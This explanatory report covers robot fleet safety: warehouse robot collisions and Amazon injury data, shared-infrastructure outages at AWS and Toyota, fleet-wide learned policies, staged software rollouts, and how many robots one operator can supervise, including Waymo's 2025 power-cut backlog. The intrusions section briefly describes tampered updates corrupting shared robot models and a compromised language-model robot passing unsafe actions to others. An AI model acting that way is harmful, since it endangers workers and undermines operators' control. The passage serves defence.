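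A collision between three robots on the grid caused a fire at Ocado's warehouse in Erith on 16 July 2021, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). About 800 staff evacuated, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters attended. Nobody was hurt. Ocado said the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and that the site was operating again two days later.

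Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided. The traffic software may have given them conflicting paths, or the cause may have been a mechanical fault or a wrong position estimate. The fire brigade's account, published a day after the fire began, lists the cause as still under investigation. The Erith fire shows that a collision between robots can endanger people who are not near them.

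### Strain from a faster pace

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. In some warehouses, including many of Amazon's, robots bring shelves to the workers who pick items. These workers walk and lift less, but the next shelf arrives sooner and they repeat the same few movements for most of a shift.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) examined the relationship between robots and injuries using annual records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries, defined as those that caused employees to miss days of work, and a 77% increase in non-severe injuries, which did not.

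The effect of these changes on total injuries depends on how common each kind was before. Suppose a warehouse without robots has two severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year. The changes that Burtch and colleagues found would bring these to 1.2 severe and 7.1 non-severe injuries, raising the total from 6 to 8.3. The total rises whenever a site starts with more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

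Earlier comparisons seemed to contradict the finding on severe injuries. Engadget reports that the investigative outlet Reveal found a 50% higher rate of serious injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. According to OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*, a coalition of US unions put the 2019 rate at 7.9 per 100 workers in robotic warehouses, more than 54% higher than in non-robotic ones.

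Different definitions probably explain much of the contradiction with the union figure. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the same coalition, the Strategic Organizing Center, counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or has to switch to lighter duties. Burtch and colleagues classify an injury that leads only to lighter duties as non-severe. A warehouse can therefore have fewer "severe" injuries by their definition and more "serious" ones by the coalition's.

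Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so the robotic sites may also have differed in size, products or workload. Burtch and colleagues report an association, but their data can't rule out every such difference as an explanation. The link with strain is more convincing because it also appears when the pace of work rises. During busy periods such as Black Friday and Prime Day, sprains and strains increased more at robotic warehouses than at the others, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures.

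Reported work targets are also higher at robotic warehouses. Carrier Management (2020), citing Reveal, reports that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones. At the higher rate, a worker has nine seconds per item instead of 36. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) also describes an analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, some of whom reported targets two to three times higher at robotic sites. Many found the work less exhausting than at older warehouses, but some described burnout or "zoning out". People who post online may not be typical of the workforce.

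Injury counts for the busiest weeks are weaker evidence than Burtch and colleagues' comparison, in which both kinds of warehouse go through the same busy season. Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries by the coalition's definition in the week of Prime Day 2024, up from 770 the week before. But people also work more hours in such weeks, and the count doesn't adjust for that.

Managers set the hourly target, so a plant could lower it and keep the same robots. The Strategic Organizing Center reports that a US Senate committee found injuries at Amazon fell markedly in 2020, after the company relaxed production pressure during the pandemic. Other pandemic measures may have contributed, but the drop suggests that a company could still reduce lifting and walking without accepting all of the extra strain.

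### The dispute over Amazon's rates

Amazon and its critics disagree partly because they emphasise different kinds of injury. The coalition calculated these rates from the records Amazon submitted to OSHA for its US warehouse and logistics sites:

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker missed work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Worker moved to lighter duties | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable injuries | 0.6 | 0.4 |
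| Total | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The rate of injuries that led to missed work fell by more than half, while the rate of those that led to lighter duties rose by more than a third. Amazon highlights the missed-work rate, which had fallen by 70% worldwide over six years according to its figures for 2025, while the rate of all recordable injuries had fallen by 43%. The coalition emphasises that the total at the US sites fell by only about a tenth between 2020 and 2024.

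Measured progress also depends on the starting year. Amazon starts from 2019, while the coalition starts from 2020 because it was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate. If relaxed production pressure lowered injuries in 2020, later progress looks smaller from that year than from 2019.

Missed work can fall because injuries have become milder, or because managers find light work for people who would previously have stayed at home. The same doubt applies to Burtch and colleagues' 40% decrease in severe injuries. If robotic warehouses had more light work to offer, some injuries would be counted as non-severe instead of severe without being any milder.

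In 2024, Amazon's US warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers by the coalition's definition, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Injuries that put workers on lighter duties explain the gap. In 2023, Amazon had 5.1 of these injuries per 100 workers and its competitors had 1.6, but Amazon's rate of injuries with missed work was slightly lower, at 1.1 compared with about 1.4.

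Amazon told The Nation (2024) that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report injuries under different codes. Amazon's own benchmark, the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, is also open to criticism, because Amazon employs 79% of the people who work in them and so largely determines the average.

The records may also be incomplete. According to the coalition's summary of the Senate investigation, Amazon's internal injury count is well above the number it reports to OSHA. Neither the coalition nor Amazon is a neutral source, because the coalition represents unions that want to organise Amazon's workers and Amazon has a reputation to protect.

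The company-wide figures combine warehouses with and without robots, so they don't show whether robots raise injury rates. InternetUA reports that Amazon calls the critical findings on robots flawed and outdated. The data do end in 2020, and Amazon has introduced new types of robot since then. Current figures that separate the two types of warehouse would allow a better test.

### What accident records leave out

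Employers write OSHA's severe injury reports, which cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same database. The reports exclude states that run their own safety programmes, including California and Washington. They also leave out bruises and near misses involving vehicles.

Even the recorded accidents are hard to find, because OSHA files them under different categories. It put the Missouri and Wisconsin collisions in a category for rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle". It used a powered vehicle category for a 2021 accident at a UPS site, in which a pole carried by a driverless vehicle hit a worker in the chest, according to RecallCheck's *UPS*. A 2017 case, in which a temporary worker stepped off a truck and was pinned against a driverless vehicle, is in a third category, according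 to RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation*.

Searching for "automated guided vehicle" also returns irrelevant cases. A 2018 report in RecallCheck's *JOHN DEERE COMPANY* uses the term for vehicles that employees were driving. Schoonover and colleagues noted in 2019 that robot injuries had no standard codes, which made it hard to establish how often they happen.

The accounts are also too short to show what the orchestration system did. RecallCheck's *Coca-Cola Refreshments* reports only that a driverless vehicle struck an employee, who broke a leg and went to hospital. To judge the software's role, an investigator would need the robot's released path, the zone map in force, recent changes to either, and the messages exchanged before the accident. None of the OSHA accounts described here includes these.

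Plants could collect some of the missing data on near misses themselves, from the reports that robots send under VDA 5050 when something enters their protective field. Somebody would still have to work out which reports involved people and which involved objects such as pallets, perhaps with camera footage. A rising number of stops for people at one crossing could then reveal a problem before anyone got hurt.

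The largest gap in the records is the number of hours people spend near robots. South Korea recorded 369 injuries in robot-related work between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. Most were accidents with industrial robots, but the injury rate can't be calculated from the count alone. If a hypothetical plant had two injuries in 400,000 hours of work near robots and another had one in 50,000 hours, the second would have fewer injuries but four times the injury rate. Even the number of robots can be uncertain. Hampshire's fire service put Ocado's Andover fleet at over 500 in its July report and over 1,000 in September.

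A short record without accidents doesn't prove that serious events are rare. Cao's trial ran 100 robots for three days without a collision, which is 7,200 robot-hours if they ran around the clock. A common statistical rule divides three by the hours without an event to get the highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, which here is one collision per 2,400 robot-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 190 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, would have about 475 collisions a year. The true rate is probably much lower, but showing that would take a far longer trial.

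## How can one fault or change affect the whole fleet?

The robots in a fleet share a wireless network, a map, software and usually a server, so one fault can stop or misdirect many of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. The estimates above don't reflect this shared risk because they multiply one robot's failure rate by the size of the fleet, as if each robot failed independently.

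Suppose each of 1,000 robots is out of service 1% of the time because of its own faults, such as worn wheels. If these faults are independent, about ten robots are down at any moment, and the probability that all of them are down is

0.01^1000 = 10^−2000

In practice, that will never happen. Now suppose all the robots depend on one server that is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. The probability that the whole fleet is idle rises to at least one in a thousand. The average robot's availability falls only from 99% to 98.9%, so a plant that tracks the average could easily miss the difference.

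A backup server helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main one. Two independent servers of this kind would be down together for about 30 seconds a year. If 5% of failures (an assumed figure) hit both because they run the same software, their shared downtime rises to about 26 minutes a year.

Toyota's backup failed in this way in August 2023. Toyota later explained that the servers that process its parts orders had run out of disk space during maintenance, and that the backup had failed similarly because it ran on the same system. By the evening shift of 29 August, 28 production lines in all 14 of its Japanese plants had stopped, according to Autocar Professional's *Toyota halts production at Japan plants due to system malfunction*. The fault was in the ordering system, so the machines on those lines could not correct it.

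### What robots do when a shared part fails

After a fault, robots may stop safely, stop where they block the site, or keep moving on bad information. The table applies to robots that follow VDA 5050 and finish their released paths when they lose contact.

| Shared part | What the robots do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless network | Finish their released paths and wait | Safe halt, or a blocked site if paths end in aisles or doorways |
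| Message broker | The same, across the whole site | The same |
| Cloud region | Finish the work they have, then get no new jobs | Usually a safe halt |
| Map | Keep driving by the wrong map | Continued motion on bad information |
| Clock | Misjudge when a permission expires | Blocked site, or continued motion on bad information |
| Software release | Repeat the same error on every robot | Any of the three |
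| Access credentials | Fail to reconnect | Safe halt or blocked site, perhaps with operators locked out |

The number of robots affected by a network fault depends on the cabling. *SD-FFR* (2020), a design for warehouse networks, describes how one broken link between the central computer and a wireless access point cuts off the vehicles that connect through it. Rerouting their messages can then overload other access points.

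Some robots stop sooner than VDA 5050 requires. *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026) models a press plant where two vehicles that carry steel sheets send each other their positions by radio. A vehicle stops if it hasn't received the other's position for a set time, and it moves again only after messages have arrived regularly for a while. This is safe, but a faulty radio on one vehicle also stops the other.

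Recovery can take longer than the original interruption. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) reports a test in which a small device, not a factory robot, needed 35.7 seconds after losing Wi-Fi to become reachable through a backup connection. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) reports that typical systems release quite short paths, so a robot cut off for that long would probably reach the end of its released path and stop.

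The same device reconnected to the message broker in less than 20 milliseconds, so a quick restart of the broker may do little harm. But a broker that stays down cuts off every robot at once. It also can't publish the CONNECTION_BROKEN notices that robots left with it, so the orchestration system has to detect the failure another way. Otherwise, the operator's screen may keep showing the robots' last known positions as if they were current. The usual remedy is a second broker, which *Protection of Vulnerable Road Users using Hybrid Vehicular Networks* (2023) recommends for a vehicle proving ground. That site also has safety procedures in case the broker fails.

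### Cloud outages

Agility Robotics makes humanoid robots that work in warehouses. The conference talk *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026) explains that the software that assigns the robots' work runs in AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The talk's slides (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026) sum up the risk as "Cloud Dependency = Blast Radius". They give no outage figures, but Amazon's own warehouses show what a cloud failure can do.

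On 7 December 2021, an outage in one AWS region, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia, disrupted Amazon's deliveries across much of the US. Scanners and other equipment in its warehouses stopped working, according to DatacenterDynamics. Managers sent some workers to an early lunch, then had them sweep floors or offered them unpaid time off. Amazon confirmed that the outage affected its logistics but didn't say how many warehouses were involved. *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021) reports that an automated program set off the failure. AWS (2021) explains that its internal network also carried monitoring and authorisation services, which engineers and operators are likely to need most during an outage.

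The same region failed again in October 2025, despite three redundant copies of the program at fault. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the copies, each in a separate location, updated the list of network addresses for a database service:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second copy installed a much newer list and began to delete old ones.
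3. The first copy, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old list, which left the service without any addresses.

Engineers had to repair the list by hand. Separate locations would have protected the service against a power cut or a broken machine, but all three copies had the same flaw. The outage and its after-effects lasted about 14.5 hours. GeekWire quoted posts by workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres who mentioned downtime there. One said they stood ready for ten hours in case the system came back. Amazon hadn't confirmed these accounts.

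Physical damage can take longer to repair. In March 2026, drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A plant cannot speed up such repairs, so it has to decide beforehand how long its robots should be able to work without the cloud.

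### Wrong maps, clocks and credentials

A wrong map is harder to notice than an outage because every screen can show normal operation while robots drive into an area where people work. This probably contributed to the hip injury in 2019. Price (2024) reports in *Agility Robotics Develops Cloud Automation Platform for Robot Fleet Management* that Agility's cloud platform shares navigation data and site maps across the fleet. This saves each robot from mapping the building itself, but an error in the shared map can reach all of them. Their scanners still stop them for many obstacles, but not reliably for a person lying on the floor or standing where the robot mutes its protective field.

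A time server that sets every robot's clock wrong can make permissions expire too late or too early. If the clocks are one minute slow, a robot treats its permission to enter a crossing as valid for a minute after it has expired, when the orchestration system may already have given the crossing to a manually driven forklift. If the clocks are one minute fast, permissions expire a minute early, and robots already in the crossing stop there under VDA 5050's default setting.

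Clocks matter even more when robots share a load. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on connected humanoids, describes two small robots that carried a stretcher by executing commands at set times. The method works only while the robots' clocks agree.

Robots usually prove their identity to the broker with digital certificates. If a plant installs all the certificates on the same day, they may all expire on the same day. During the October 2025 outage, some AWS database servers couldn't renew their credentials. An automatic process tried to replace those servers, but no new ones were available. The last of the affected databases returned almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

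The people who should intervene can lose access too. Many AWS customers couldn't sign in to their control screens for about an hour and a half. Agility's slides list "break glass" access, an emergency way in when the normal one fails. They also call for short-lived credentials, which limit what a thief can do with them. But one-hour credentials will expire during a 14-hour outage unless an on-site server can renew them.

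### What local fallback costs

Local fallback means robots or an on-site computer can continue some of the work when the central system is unreachable. Amazon's delivery drivers improvised a version of this in 2021. Soper (2021) reports in *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* that drivers who already had a route put their phones in airplane mode and continued, while those without one had nothing to do. A robot with a stored job list could also keep working for a while, but it would not receive new orders or changes to the traffic plan.

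For longer outages, a plant needs an edge server that can assign jobs and control traffic itself. The plant has to buy the server, keep its map, software and credentials up to date, and regularly test switching over to it. The plant also has to choose which functions to give up during an outage. For example, the edge server might keep assigning deliveries of parts to the line but postpone moves between warehouses.

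When the connection returns, the two sides may have different records. The cloud software might still list a pallet as waiting at the dock twenty minutes after a robot delivered it. Agility's slides therefore require commands that robots can receive twice without doing the work twice. An order numbered 1234 to bring a particular rack meets this requirement, but "bring another rack" doesn't. The slides also recommend an "unknown" state, so that software doesn't treat an old position as a current one.

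A fallback also has to detect the fault. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. In October 2025, the system returned invalid data instead, and the site blocked legitimate customers. Similarly, a robot that uses its stored map only when the server stops responding would still accept a wrong map from the server.

Restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. After AWS had restored its database, a management program tried to renew its links to a huge number of servers. Many attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so the program made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program. A robot fleet could face a similar rush of reconnections, which is a reason to restart it one area at a time. Even once the fleet is running again, a warehouse with 10% spare capacity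 and a steady flow of orders needs five hours to clear the backlog from a half-hour stop.

Computing on the robot avoids some of these problems but uses its battery. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Figure 02, a humanoid that runs for about five hours on a charge. Its two onboard graphics processors (GPUs) use up to half of its power, so moving their work to a server could extend its running time to as much as ten hours.

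Humanoids can't leave all their control to a server, because they have to balance even when a message is late. In a simulation reviewed by Nguyen and colleagues, a walking humanoid tolerated a constant delay of only 3 milliseconds when an edge server controlled it entirely, but 25 milliseconds when it handled fast corrections itself. In another test, simulated humanoids fell on rough ground because a real radio network delivered their data too slowly. If many physical humanoids depended on such a network for balance, one slowdown could make several of them fall at once.

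### How a learned skill reaches every robot

Many newer robots use a learned policy, a trained program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. A fleet can share one policy and improve it with every robot's experience. Researchers have tested this on physical robots.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The robots sent recordings of their attempts, and of people taking over to correct them, to a central training program. The program updated the shared policy and periodically sent the new version to all 16 robots, so a person's correction to one robot could change how the other 15 moved. The average success rate reached 95%.

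A larger experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), pooled the attempts of up to 96 robots. Operators made no further corrections and only reset the workspace and labelled each attempt a success or failure. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more heavily on what the successful robots had done in those moments. In a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that hadn't supplied training data.

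During the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to faults. A bad policy update would affect more than one robot. If an operator labelled damaged packages as successes, training could cause the whole fleet to repeat the mistake. The robots may also run different versions of the policy during training, so somebody who has watched one robot can't be sure how the next will move.

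With ROSA, robots share a pool of GPUs that runs the policy. Each robot sends its camera images to the pool and gets back a short sequence of movements. Motor control and emergency stopping remain on the robot. Jiang and colleagues tested ROSA on one physical arm and on up to 64 virtual robots, so the robot factory in the paper is still hypothetical.

Sharing GPUs made much better use of the hardware. In the most demanding workload, eight shared GPUs served 32 virtual robots and delivered 89.4 movements a second on time. When each of the four models a robot needed had its own GPU, the same eight GPUs could serve only two robots and delivered 7.4 movements a second on time.

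The shared GPU pool can also be a common cause of failure. With 32 robots, two simpler ways of dividing the same GPUs delivered nothing on time because requests arrived faster than the GPUs could process them. ROSA avoids this by limiting how often each robot sends a request. In its example settings, a robot that misses a deadline stops and asks again, and after three misses in a row it calls a person. With those settings, all 32 robots would probably have called a person within seconds under the overload that the simpler methods produced.

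ROSA can keep spare GPUs ready with the models loaded, though the tests didn't include a GPU failure. The spares run the same models, so they don't help if a model's output is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a more ambitious, hypothetical car plant. One humanoid discovers a wrist movement that seats a difficult trim clip, and the fleet receives the correction after someone has validated it. The software has to adapt the movement for robots with different hands. Their survey warns that sharing can spread errors as well as skills, and it proposes checking updates before they reach the fleet, introducing them gradually and recording where they came from. Each robot would also keep enough protection on board to stay safe without the network. None of the experience-sharing studies the survey compares examined how an unsafe update might spread, so these proposals still need testing.

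### Intrusions

Robots of the same model and software release have the same weaknesses. Once somebody discloses a flaw, an intruder who can exploit it on one robot can probably exploit it on the others until the plant fixes it or blocks access. A flaw in the orchestration system is more serious because that system already has permission to command every robot. An intruder who exploits it could stop production, block an exit or change a map without altering the robots' own software.

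Giving each robot its own credentials lets the plant revoke a stolen set without stopping the fleet. If the broker also lets each robot publish only its own reports, the thief can't use those credentials to send orders to other robots. Agility's slides also call for encrypted connections that start from the device, staff access that lasts only as long as needed, and a record of who connected. Dividing the network by hall can keep an intruder on one hall's network from reaching robots in another.

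The safety controller should not accept changes over the ordinary network, so that an intruder who sends a robot to the wrong place can't also switch off its protective stop.

Intruders can also attack a fleet through its learned policies. Nguyen and colleagues describe research in which tampered updates corrupt a shared model. They also describe a filter that tries to detect updates that don't fit genuine local training. In teams of robots controlled by language models, a compromised robot can also pass unsafe actions to others through its messages. A plant that shares skills therefore needs to control who can contribute training data as well as who can send commands.

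Investigators may have to wait for evidence. One test device took 35.7 seconds to reconnect after the Wi-Fi failed, so the record of an action taken just before the failure would have arrived at least that late. An operator can't conclude from an empty log that nothing happened.

### Introducing a change in stages

A new release should first run in simulation, which can reveal traffic jams and obvious errors without risk to anyone. Passing isn't enough, because the simulation may share the release's wrong map or its assumptions about how people behave. Outdated information can cause trouble in other software too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon added more human review after an AI agent drew inaccurate advice from an old wiki and the company's retail website failed.

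*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes the next steps for a single robot arm. After validation, the new version runs in "shadow" mode, which normally means processing live data without controlling the machine. It then controls the arm for a limited trial period. If the trial fails, the system restores the previous version and records the rollback.

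A few robots can run the new release while the others keep the old one, so that the two can be compared. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the example of robots that open vials in a laboratory. Both groups work at the same time, so a difficult batch of vials affects both. The comparison also has to be made separately for each type of hardware. Suppose a release raises the success rate from 95% to 97% on 170 robots with one gripper but lowers it from 95% to 85% on 20 robots with another. The fleet's average still rises to 95.7%, so the average alone would not show the decline on the second gripper.

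Small trials miss rare faults. If five robots run for 24 hours without an accident, the rule of three used earlier can exclude only rates above one accident per 40 robot-hours. At that rate, 190 robots would have almost five accidents an hour. A plant should therefore expand the trial in steps and keep watching the robots after each step.

Old and new releases also have to work side by side during the trial. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), which tested staged updates on a simulated arm, leaves fleets to future work but notes that updating all robots at once changes the whole fleet in one step, while updating them one by one leaves it mixed for a while. A mixed fleet could be dangerous if robots on the old release pass on the left and those on the new release pass on the right. The plant would then have to update all the robots in an area while they are parked.

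An urgent security fix makes gradual updates harder to justify, because each robot remains vulnerable until it is updated. Disconnecting the waiting robots from the vulnerable service, or parking them, can allow time for a short trial of the fix.

If a release performs badly, the plant should stop the rollout and take the affected robots out of service. *Physical AI* recommends restoring the earlier software together with its matching settings, checking the calibration, and having the robot pass a physical test before it returns to work. Rollback can't undo what has already happened, such as a spilled sample, and restoring an old map may make things worse. If workers have already moved the racks, the old map will show the racks where they used to be.

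A map change therefore needs a check on the floor before robots may enter the area. Because a robot can miss messages about new zones, a careful plant would keep the area closed until every robot has confirmed the new version. Meanwhile, someone would walk through the area, check the racks, exits and workstations against the new map, and ask the people who work there whether they ever stand in a place marked as free. One robot could then drive through slowly while a person watches from outside its path, before the operator opens the area to the rest.

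## How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise before the robots wait too long for help. It depends mainly on how often each robot needs help and how long the help takes, but also on whether several robots need it at once. An operator who is reopening an area after a map change, for example, usually has other robots waiting because they have lost their position, found no load at the pickup point or stopped in front of a pallet.

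### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably well after a person last attended to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it working well again. The share of one person's attention that a robot takes up is

IT / (NT + IT)

and fan-out (FO) is the inverse:

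FO = (NT + IT) / IT

If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, it takes up two of every 22 minutes, or 9% of the operator's time. One person could therefore supervise 11 such robots.

Eleven robots is the best case, because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator is busy for all 22 minutes of every cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that limit, one person could supervise at most seven of these robots, which would keep the operator busy 64% of the time.

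The operator spends most of the two minutes thinking. They have to choose a robot, understand its situation, decide what it should do and turn that decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. This step takes longer in a mixed fleet, where the operator also has to remember, for example, that a line-guided robot can't drive around the pallet in front of it.

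Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next, but a poor rule wastes time. If the software shows each robot in turn, an urgent case may wait. If it ranks robots by lack of progress, one with a broken wheel stays at the top of the list even though nobody can fix it from a screen.

A plant can also raise fan-out without gaining anything. Robots that drive at half speed take longer to need help, so their neglect time rises while deliveries fall. A better test is to add robots until the plant's output stops rising. Even then, crowded aisles may be limiting output rather than the operator.

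### Waiting, switching and lost awareness

The basic formula leaves out the time a robot spends waiting for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell add it as WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If we assume that each robot in the example waits three minutes before anyone attends to it, fan-out falls from 11 to 20 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 5.

A robot waits either because the operator is busy with another robot or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones. The participants were students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, and none had operated drones professionally. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

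Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. In the more demanding session, including all the waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. A cut of that size would reduce the 11 robots to between four and seven.

The 36% reduction came with the most automated display, which carried out critical actions unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another display pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users spent so long improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed attention. Only three people used each display, so individual differences may explain part of this, but the same problem could plausibly occur in a plant whose software keeps suggesting better routes.

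Switching between robots also takes time, because the operator has to leave one problem and work out what is happening in another. If that adds half a minute to each interaction, the basic formula gives nine robots instead of 11. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure switching time separately, since mouse clicks don't show when a person has understood a new situation.

It also matters which robot the supervisor attends to. Spending two minutes on a robot that is blocking an aisle helps more than spending them on one stopped in a corner. Jacob Crandall, Cummings and colleagues later worked on computing the effect of this choice.

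More recently, *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) corrected earlier models by distinguishing how long a robot can run by itself from how long its operator believes it can. In the study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, and the new model predicted it better. The less accurate the operator's belief is, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robots' capabilities make possible.

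Suppose a robot can run unattended for 20 minutes, but the operator doesn't trust it and checks on it after eight. The basic formula then gives only five robots. If the operator instead believes the robot can run for 30 minutes, it may stand still for ten before anyone looks.

### One operator and a queue of calls

Suppose a fleet of 100 robots makes 50 calls for help an hour, and each call takes an average of one minute. These figures are assumed. Fifty minutes of work an hour may sound manageable, but calls come at random, so many arrive while the operator is still dealing with an earlier one. In the simplest queueing model, with one operator, random arrivals and calls that vary randomly in length, the mean wait is

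W = ρ / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of calls that arrive per minute, μ is the number the operator can handle per minute, and ρ = λ / μ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 50 calls an hour, λ is 0.833 and μ is 1, so the mean wait is 0.833 / 0.167 = 5 minutes.

| Calls per hour | Operator busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 43 seconds |
| 42 | 70% | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
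| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |

Cutting calls from 50 to 25 an hour reduces the wait to one-seventh, while raising them from 50 to 55 more than doubles the wait.

Waits also vary widely around the mean. At 50 calls an hour, one call in six gets an immediate answer, and roughly one in six waits more than ten minutes. About four robots are waiting in the queue at any moment, and if they are stopped in narrow aisles, the robots behind them may call too.

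The basic formula does not account for queueing. When each robot calls once every two hours and needs one minute of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 120. But with 120 robots, the operator would get 60 calls an hour and be busy every minute, and in the queueing model the queue would grow without limit.

Adding a second operator cuts the mean wait by much more than half. At 50 calls an hour, it drops from five minutes to about 13 seconds if both operators answer calls from the same queue. If each had a separate queue of 25 calls an hour, the mean wait would be longer, at 43 seconds, because one operator could be idle while a robot waited for the other.

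### When 30 robots call at once

The model assumes that calls are independent, but they aren't when robots rely on the same wrong map or failed server. Suppose 30 of the 100 robots call in the same minute. If the operator is free and no other robots call, the first robot gets help immediately, the last waits 29 minutes, and the mean wait is 14.5 minutes.

Other robots will keep calling, though. At the usual rate of 50 calls an hour, the operator reduces the backlog by only ten an hour and needs three hours to clear it. If the stopped robots made no new calls while they waited, clearing it would take a little under two hours.

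The incident barely shows in the daily average. In a plant that runs around the clock, it would raise the day's calls from 1,200 to 1,230 and the operator's average workload from 83% to 85%.

In the robot-learning experiments in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), one robot needed 42 seconds of help during 1,365 seconds of work with test tubes. At that rate, one operator shared by ten robots would be busy 31% of the time on average, and the same calculation for three other tasks gives 9% to 24%. The paper warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait for help. It suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help, but does not test either idea on several robots.

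### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis went through such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

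In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable trouble at first. Requests rose well above the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 retrievals and says stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

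City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report the stalled cars, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet count includes parked cars, and the agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, so the figure doesn't mean that one person can monitor 43 cars.

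It doesn't show the agents' workload either, because Waymo hasn't said how often its cars ask for help. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none said how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A shortage of free agents probably explains the long waits better than network delay does. Waymo gives typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to agents in the US and 250 to those abroad, far too little to explain a two-minute stop. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 agents would have had about 12 requests each, on top of those from other cities.

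Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. A factory could similarly group 30 alarms with the same cause into one, which the operator could resolve with one decision. But a wrong decision would affect all 30 robots, so it makes sense to try it on one first.

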